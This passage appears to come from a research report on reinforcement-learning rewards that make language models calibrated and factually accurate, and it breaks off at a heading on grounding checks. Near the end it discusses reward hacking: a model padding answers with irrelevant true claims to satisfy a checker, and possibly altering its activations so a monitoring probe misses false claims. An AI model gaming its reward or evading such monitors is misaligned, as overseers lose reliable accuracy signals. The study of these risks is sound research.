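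Tan and colleagues did see it on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions with some of the source paragraphs removed at random, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
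| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems, but accuracy fell by only about one point when all the source paragraphs were present. Reducing the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its normal strength also prevented the problem, so a developer can avoid it by checking the arithmetic before training.

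### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

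| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: calibration error | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

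On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one point and almost eliminated calibration error. The model still gave wrong answers, but it now stated low confidence in many of them. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model made up a name and gave it 25% confidence, while the model rewarded only for correctness made up a different name and gave it 100%.

The correctness-only model gave a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost every HotpotQA answer. Because 37% of those answers were wrong, its calibration error was 0.37. This was lower than the untrained model's 0.53 only because the correctness-only model answered more questions correctly. On the unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

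Other evidence on correctness-only training is mixed. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards and found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident models. GPT-4 also lost calibration in post-training, though that included RLHF. But *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness-only training slightly improved both the calibration and the AUROC of a small model on competition mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

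The separate classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the first model's response and predicts whether the answer is right. It nearly matches RLCR on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10 on familiar problems, and the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence stays more reliable on unfamiliar questions.

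RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence. This helps, but the reward matters more. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. Abstention training teaches a model which side of one threshold an answer falls on, but not how far it is from that threshold. A model trained this way did little better than the correctness-only model, with an error of 0.31 when the researchers told it to answer every question and state its confidence.

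The analyses were generic on mathematics, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up with 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

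### ByteDance's route from penalties to probabilities

Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance's research group Seed, arrived at the same reward by starting from the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues. They first tried the rubric directly. Each training prompt stated a random confidence threshold t, and the reward subtracted t/(1 − t) for an error. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty.

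They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence q. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if q is at least t. An accepted answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a rejected one earns 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which are RLCR's rewards. The squared penalty therefore gives equal weight to cautious users, who set high thresholds, and adventurous users, who set low ones. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give high thresholds more weight, and Tan and colleagues prove that under any such weighting, a model can't gain reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

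The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. GPT-5 had no extra training, only a prompt asking for its confidence. The calibration error is a smoothed version that does not depend on how answers are grouped.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
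| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model became better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its own right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues emphasise a related measure, how much the ratio of right to wrong answers rises when users reject low-confidence answers. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, their figures imply that rejecting answers raised the small model's ratio from 0.65 to about 1.5, and GPT-5's from 2.1 to about 2.6. The small model's ratio rose more, but a GPT-5 user would still see fewer errors for each right answer.

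Some of the skill carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained on mathematics got only 6% of the questions right, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues describe the calibration error as on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was close to Gemini's 0.45, but higher than Grok-4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10. An error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy also means that the model's average confidence was probably around 50%, far too high for a user to trust.

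Researchers have since returned to thresholds in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training a model to answer or abstain according to the confidence target a user states, without a separate rule that converts confidence into a decision. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two approaches for answers based on retrieved documents, applying a Brier penalty to answers and rewarding abstentions according to how often the model's other attempts at the question were right.

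### A confidence for each claim

A single confidence score for the whole answer is of little use for a biography in which the birthplace is certain and the dates are guesses. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to split its answer into individual claims and give each one a confidence score. A program can then drop the claims that score below a chosen threshold and write the final answer from the rest.

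Adding a Brier term to the reward for correct claims did not work well. About 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9, whether the claims were true or not. As training made more claims correct, high confidence drew a smaller Brier penalty on average. GRPO also compares whole answers, and two answers to the same question contain different claims. The difference in their rewards therefore depends mostly on which claims are true and very little on how well the stated confidences match the claims' accuracy.

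Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence separately. They had a larger model correct the confidences in an answer without changing its claims, then trained the smaller model to prefer the corrected version. They then rewarded true claims, excluding the words that express confidence from that update. On FactBench, a set of open-ended questions, these two steps raised the share of supported claims from 78.1% to 84.4%, and AUROC from 0.61 to 0.67. Joint training achieved almost the same share of supported claims (83.9%) but a lower AUROC (0.62). At an AUROC of 0.67, a false claim still gets a higher confidence than a true one about a third of the time, so a confidence threshold will drop many true claims and keep some false ones.

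### Calibrated but uninformative

A reward can also lower calibration error without making the stated confidences more useful, as in the example where every answer gets 60%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise.

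The researchers trace the problem to the confidence levels that models state before reinforcement learning. Three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they were highly confident even when wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. If a model states a low one once in a thousand responses, a group of 32 attempts will include one only about 3% of the time. The model in this experiment learned to move between a few high values, which corrected its average confidence but not its judgement of individual answers. Its average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

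Damani and colleagues' own results also suggest that RLCR works less well on Qwen3-8B. It lowered the model's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23, but lowered the older Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.37 to 0.03. On unfamiliar datasets, however, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71, so the failure Wang and colleagues found does not always occur.

To address this, they add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for every target so that the model practises the whole range. It learns confidence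 from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five confidence-training methods, they report better calibration and separation of right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy.

Even good calibration only describes groups of answers. When a calibrated model states 90% confidence, one in ten of those answers is wrong, and you can't tell which from the number. Calibration can also hide differences between subjects. Answers stated at 70% could be right 90% of the time in geography and 50% of the time on drug doses, and if there were equal numbers of each, the model would look perfectly calibrated at 70%.

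### New kinds of question

RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, half the untrained model's but seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. The error varied widely by dataset. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. The model must have been mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got only 12% of answers right, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. Its confidence did not change enough with the difficulty of the questions. The correctness-only model had an error of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it claimed near-certainty everywhere and happened to be right on 91% of that dataset's questions.

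Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the mutually exclusive ones. The total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar datasets, so the model could be confident in contradictory answers.

### What users do with the number

Words such as "probably" avoid false precision, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a long line of research in which people attached widely different probabilities to the same words. Numbers remove that ambiguity, though a model that hasn't been trained to give them may use them badly. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for doubt. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. Training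 can close that gap. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model trained to predict numerical confidence performed about as well as models trained to hedge in words.

People respond to an AI system's certainty, but the effect can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in them from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Some participants also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, but this changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. These ratings do not show whether people made better decisions.

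Trust does not always rise with stated confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. The paper argues that calibration alone cannot show whether people will rely on a model too much, and that researchers must also measure how people behave.

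*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research finding that users overestimate how accurate language models are, and that longer explanations raise users' confidence whether or not the answer is right. The uncertainty analysis in RLCR responses lengthens them from an average of 113 tokens to 249 on HotpotQA. Showing users this analysis could therefore raise their trust in an answer even when the model's stated confidence is 25%.

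## How can long answers be rewarded for accuracy?

Most of the rewards described so far compare a short answer with an answer key, but a request such as "Tell me about Marie Curie's life" has no key. One good biography might concentrate on her laboratory work and another on her family, and they could share few sentences. Comparing the response with a reference text would therefore penalise a good answer for choosing different facts. A single verdict of right or wrong also cannot represent a response that mixes true and false statements.

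### Checking an answer claim by claim

Researchers split a long answer into single factual statements and judge each one. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this claim-level checking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how FActScore and its successors work. A language model breaks the answer into claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. A search tool retrieves passages about each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it. If 24 of 30 claims are supported, the answer's precision is 80%. Many papers call the other 20% the hallucination rate, meaning a percentage of claims, not of questions.

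VeriScore, a later method, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, and it searches the web instead of Wikipedia. With either method, an unsupported claim may still be true, because the search may have missed the right page. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Measuring omissions would require a list of all the facts the answer should contain, which nobody has.

Another obstacle is that checking answers can be expensive or slow. Min and colleagues estimated that paying people to check an answer costs about $4. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training that needs many thousands of scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. The score serves as a training reward, though a product can also use the same kind of check to filter finished answers.

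### Small error rates add up

A model that is wrong on only 1% of its claims can still make errors in many of its long answers. If an answer contains 20 claims and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so 18% of such answers contain at least one error. With 60 claims, 45% do. To keep 95% of its 20-claim answers free of errors, the model could be wrong on only about one claim in 390.

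Errors in long answers seem to cluster. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Xiaomi and Peking University tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs. Its answers averaged 22.6 claims, of which 89.9% were supported. If errors were independent, about 9% of the answers would have been free of them, but 38% were. Differences in answer length may explain some of this gap. The rest may arise because the model knows little about some subjects or because it builds later claims on an early mistake. A reader who finds one error in a long answer therefore has more reason to doubt the rest of it.

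### From ranked answers to a reward for each claim

In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, an early attempt to train on automatic factuality scores. It uses the scores to pair more accurate answers with less accurate ones, then trains the model on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. However, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. They also rank whole answers, so a false date in the better answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer.

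Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to fix both problems with a method called RLFH. The model being trained writes an answer, splits it into sentences and then into claims, and compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels the claim correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim is:

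truthfulness reward = α × (value of the label) × (value of the informativeness rating)

The label is positive for true claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones. An error about something important lowers the reward more than an error about a detail. The constant α sets the weight of truthfulness. The training program attaches the reward to the last word piece of each claim, so PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, can treat true and false claims in the same answer differently.

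Each sentence also gets a second reward for the information it contains. This reward grows with the logarithm of the sentence's total information, so the first informative claim adds much more than the fifth, and a sentence with nothing informative gets a penalty. Wen, Lou and colleagues added this reward because a model could otherwise avoid errors by refusing most questions or answering very briefly.

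The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies. The researchers ran FactTune themselves as a baseline, in its DPO form and in a supervised form. Precision is averaged over answers.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 12.5 | 48.7% | 84% |
| FactTune, DPO | 18.1 | 12.3 | 50.6% | 85% |
| FactTune, supervised | 5.7 | 4.0 | 54.1% | 99% |
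| RLFH | 17.3 | 11.0 | 55.8% | 79% |

The supervised model has higher precision than the DPO model but gives less than a third as many correct facts. RLFH kept almost all the correct claims, but the gain was modest and the model answered fewer questions. The losses were larger with Qwen2.5-7B, where correct claims fell from 20.9 to 17.5 and the share of biographies it attempted fell from 73% to 59%, while precision rose from 46.7% to 52.3%.

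Later researchers still consider how to assign credit within an answer an unsolved problem. *BALTO* (2026) argues that existing methods that reward individual tokens either still depend on a signal for the whole response or don't balance credit well.

### Reaching 100% by leaving things out

Suppose a model writes a biography with 16 true claims and four false ones, for a precision of 80%. After training, it gives only the person's nationality, profession, century and best-known work, all correctly, so its precision is 100%. The new answer avoids four errors but loses 12 true claims, or three for each error avoided. By the scoring rule used earlier for abstention, that is an improvement only if one error does more harm than three true claims do good.

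A precision reward favours this kind of cutting because adding a claim can lower the expected score even when the claim is probably true. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected precision from F/T to (F + p)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if p is greater than F/T. In an answer with 90% precision, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected score. This threshold rises as the answer's precision improves, unlike the fixed confidence threshold set by a penalty for errors.

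### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward to prevent this. They first released their paper in August 2025 and revised it in July 2026. For a response in the right format, the reward is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims scores 0. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, which the original model judges by comparing the new answer with its own. Relevance matters, the researchers explain, because a model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well for precision and detail.

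Similarly, in their early experiments, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows the reward for three versions of the biography above, using the weights from Meta's experiments. It assumes that the judge prefers the two longer versions, but not the short one, to the original model's answer.

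| Reward | 16 true, 4 false | 4 true | 16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, F/T | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta's precision term, F/(T + 1) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| Precision and relevance, μ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.04 |

The best answer keeps the 16 true claims and drops the false ones, but a model can't always tell which claims are false. If it has to choose between the first two versions, plain precision strongly favours the short one. Adding 1 to the denominator removes most of that advantage, because an answer with only a few true claims no longer gets a perfect score. With a large detail term or the relevance term, the longer version scores higher.

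The researchers tested these combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 7,000 factual questions written by another model. On 3,000 of these, they trained Llama to imitate the most accurate of ten answers it had written, each with its reasoning. They then trained it on the other 4,000 with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier. The figures are averages over six sets of long-answer questions, and GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

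| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

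The second and third rows look best on the two factual measures, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the responses and found that the detail term had led the model to add general, true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision term stopped this. It lowered precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by only one per answer, and it raised the share of comparisons won from 43.5% to 54.4%. The problem returned when the detail term was given a heavy weight.

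The researchers describe three terms, but their main model sets λ to zero and so uses only two. They warn that training for precision alone can make answers much shorter, yet in this table the number of supported claims rose even without a detail term. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. With it, an answer with one claim, which is true, scores 0.5, while an answer with 30 claims, all true, scores 0.97.

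DPO on pairs from the same pipeline reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. The researchers had chosen pairs of similar length to keep the model from learning that shorter answers are better, so it probably learned to exploit something besides length.

The gains are large, but the trained model is still unreliable on hard subjects. On biographies, its precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims still lacked support. The reward for a plain "I don't know" is also at most a relevance point. Its precision term is 0, compared with 0.33 for an answer with one true and one false claim.

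The paper also adds evidence to the dispute over reasoning models. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, but in this paper R1 did worse on long answers. Its precision was 44.7%, against 55.0% for V3, and it gave fewer supported claims. A model that recalls single facts better is evidently not always more accurate over several paragraphs.

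### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues against graded scores. Its reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

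This reward penalizes uncertain claims more than precision does. Adding a claim that has probability p of being right multiplies the chance of earning the reward by p, so any claim that is less than certain lowers the expected reward. In the biography example, the error-free answers with 4 and 16 claims both earn 1, as does "I don't know." The reward doesn't discourage the model from saying almost nothing, so training has to rely on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent that.

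In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions from real chatbot conversations and tested it on biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the dropped claims were unsupported. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 54.7 to 53.9, while a model trained with VeriScore as the reward fell to 42.2.

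In a separate test, the researchers cut the penalty to a third of its strength, and the model gave short, uninformative answers and scored worse on AlpacaEval. They also stopped training early if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The good result therefore depends on choosing these settings carefully as well as on the reward.

The model also learned to abstain on short questions. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its error rate there fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. These figures imply that it gave about 2.4 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, or lost about 0.05 correct answers for each error it avoided. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.21 correct answers per error avoided.

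The comparison with VeriScore does not settle whether graded rewards are worse. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, their baseline uses VeriScore alone as the reward, without the relevance term that stopped the drift in Meta's experiments. Checking for contradictions also misses invented details that no retrieved page mentions. Such misses are more likely because the training program searched only a small set of pages saved in advance for each question. However, the final tests required support for each claim, and the model improved on them, so it did not rely mainly on inventing such details.

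### Shorter answers in the Xiaomi study

Wang, Yang and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, but they removed the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. A long answer earns 1 only if a judge model finds support for every claim. The reward then subtracts up to 0.2 for repetition or garbled text and up to 0.2 for a thin answer. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on short questions, questions about a supplied document, and open-ended questions answered from memory.

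Precision rose in all their long-answer tests, and the number of claims fell. Multiplying the average number of claims by precision shows how many true claims the models lost. The FACTS Grounding questions in the table are about a supplied document. The last column divides the true claims lost by the errors avoided.

| Test and model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | True claims lost per error avoided |
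|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | none |
| Biographies, MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 0.09 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 3.2 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 2.4 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.9 |
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 3.9 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the models became more accurate and lost almost no true claims. On the other two tests, where most claims were already right, they gave up two to four true claims for each error they avoided. That is still better than dropping claims at random, which would have removed about nine true claims per error from Qwen3-4B's answers on LongFact. But someone asking a model to explain a document it has just read would now get roughly half as many correct points. Chen, Asai and colleagues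 also improved accuracy with little loss, but they too tested biographies, which a small model mostly gets wrong, so their result may not carry over to subjects that the model knows well.

The share of answers without errors can also be misleading. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 5.0% to 44.2% on biographies after training, but Wang, Yang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct. The trained model refused about 30% of these questions, so many of its error-free answers were refusals.

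The researchers tried two other ways to restore detail. One gave a reward when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This made answers longer but had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between short, accurate answers and detailed ones that are more likely to contain errors. Meta's results are more encouraging because precision and the number of supported claims rose together, but its starting model was wrong on more than half of its claims and had more room to improve.

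The two groups that used all-or-nothing rewards also disagree about how much the form of the reward matters. When Wang, Yang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that were supported, precision was slightly higher and other results differed little.

They also tested checking the model's reasoning as well as its answer, as Li and Ng did. Checking every claim in the reasoning helped when the model had a document to read but made results worse on LongFact, possibly because the judge counted tentative thoughts as false claims even when the model later corrected them. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave steadier results. The figures above come from models trained this way.

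This training is also limited in ordinary use because it depends on an instruction in the prompt. The researchers told the model in half of its training prompts to reply "I don't know" when a question had no answer, and omitted that instruction from the other half. When they tested the model without the instruction, it identified none of the unanswerable questions. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a product gives the model before the user's message.

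### Reading the reward from the model's activations

All these rewards require checking every training answer against the evidence again, which is slow and expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces that check with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, as input and can detect the internal signals of uncertainty mentioned earlier. Developers can use probes just to flag doubtful statements, but Prasad and colleagues use a probe's output as a reward, which they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools, which help developers see what happens inside a model.

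The researchers applied RLFR to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They first collected its answers to about 21,000 questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly five million claims from these answers and checked them with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims, found no support for 23%, and could not classify the rest. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the repairs.

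The researchers used these labels to train four probes. The first finds where a claim begins and ends, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is made up. The third predicts whether a correction replaces the error with a true statement, and the fourth predicts whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

In training, Gemma writes an answer and the first two probes flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be made up. Gemma is told which claim is in doubt and writes 32 attempts to deal with it, each of which can keep, retract or correct the claim. The reward for a correction is its probe's predicted probability that it succeeds. The reward for a retraction is its probe's score reduced by about a third, because retracting is easier and the researchers wanted more corrections. Vague attempts get no reward, and unreadable ones get a penalty of 0.2.

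The finished system also uses the probes when it answers a question. When they flag a doubtful claim, Gemma writes up to 32 repairs, and the reward probes help pick the best one. The program inserts that repair into the answer, and Gemma continues writing from there. In one answer about a court case, Gemma interrupted its text with "actually, let me check that" and wrote that the case had not involved a raid on a logging operation.

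### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the whole system reduced unsupported claims by 58% on 999 test questions. The averages in their appendix show how the reduction builds up.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | none |
| Trained Gemma, no corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
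| Unsupported claims repaired by those corrections | 7.4 | 12.5 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in how Gemma writes when it isn't interrupted. The largest part comes from Gemma making fewer false claims after a correction appears in its answer, either because it no longer builds on the first error or because it becomes more careful. The last 12.5 points come from the corrections themselves.

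Much of this effect occurs without the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, reports that the original Gemma had a 24.9% in-context reduction when the researchers prompted it for corrections at the places the probes flagged. With the repairs included, the paper's figures imply a total reduction of about 31% for this untrained system. The training and the choice among 32 candidates therefore added about 27 percentage points. Ordinary supervised training on the same graded repairs reached 39% in a single run.

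RLFR did not shorten answers as the other rewards did. The original model made 63.6 claims per answer, while the trained model made 63.4 without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs of uncorrected answers. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall of two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The probes caught only 56% of the unsupported claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were actually supported. The original Gemma kept about 38% of those wrongly flagged claims. After training, it changed or withdrew nearly all of them, probably because it was rewarded only for corrections and retractions, never for keeping a claim. The system therefore damaged about 0.9 supported claims per answer while repairing 3.1 unsupported ones, or 0.29 damaged for each one repaired.

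About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In the answer about the court case, Gemma later generated a statement that it had no knowledge of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model, trained with corrections already in its text, would not do this, but they have not tested it.

The method is attractive because it is cheap. The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. Goodfire's post gives about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards alone, so the exact saving is uncertain, though very large by either figure.

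### Can a model learn to satisfy the detector?

Any automatic reward for truth depends on a detector, and training may teach a model to score well on the detector instead of telling the truth. For example, the irrelevant legal facts in the answer about Leon Wildes satisfied a claim checker. If the detector is a probe, the model might also keep making false claims but change its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. The reward would then be unreliable, and developers could no longer use the probe to monitor the model.

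Goodfire replies that its reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes the new text. The model in training therefore cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by writing different words. After training, the researchers also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes selected repairs about as well as before, which suggests that training had not disturbed the signals they read.

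The frozen copy does not rule out the first danger, since a model could still find wording that the copy misreads. Prasad and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because Gemini's grades for the repairs improved along with the reward, but they concede that more training might change this. The share of caught errors that Gemma properly corrected in a single attempt rose from about 4% to 17% in answers without inserted corrections. A weak detector can do harm. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded Gemma according to its own written verdicts on its repairs, and it hallucinated more.

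All of these results come from Goodfire's own experiments. Gemini supplied both the labels that trained the probes and the grades that tested the finished system, so the tests would miss any mistake that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked samples of the grades by hand to reduce this risk. To address the same problem, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in testing. Their gains held up under the second checker, which is some evidence that their model had not merely learned to satisfy the first. But because of the cost, they did not have people check the answers.

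## How well do filters that check answers against sources work?

The most common claim check used as an output filter is a grounding check, which tests whether a source supports each claim in an answer. The result depends on the quality of the source as well as on the answer.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot for the current interest rate, and the model replies, "The interest rate is 5%. You can repay early without a fee." The filter first splits this answer into two claims. It then needs a source, which the bank supplies or a search tool retrieves. Many products already have one because they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers.

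Here the source is the single sentence "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." A checking model scores how well the source supports each claim, and the program compares the scores with a threshold set by the developer. The first claim might score 0.05 and the second 0.3, so both would fail a threshold of 0.6. The first fails because the source contradicts it, and the second because the source doesn't mention it, though it may well be true.

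If every claim passes, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise the program can show it with a warning, rewrite the failed claims, block the whole answer or send it to an employee.

### Grounding checks from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

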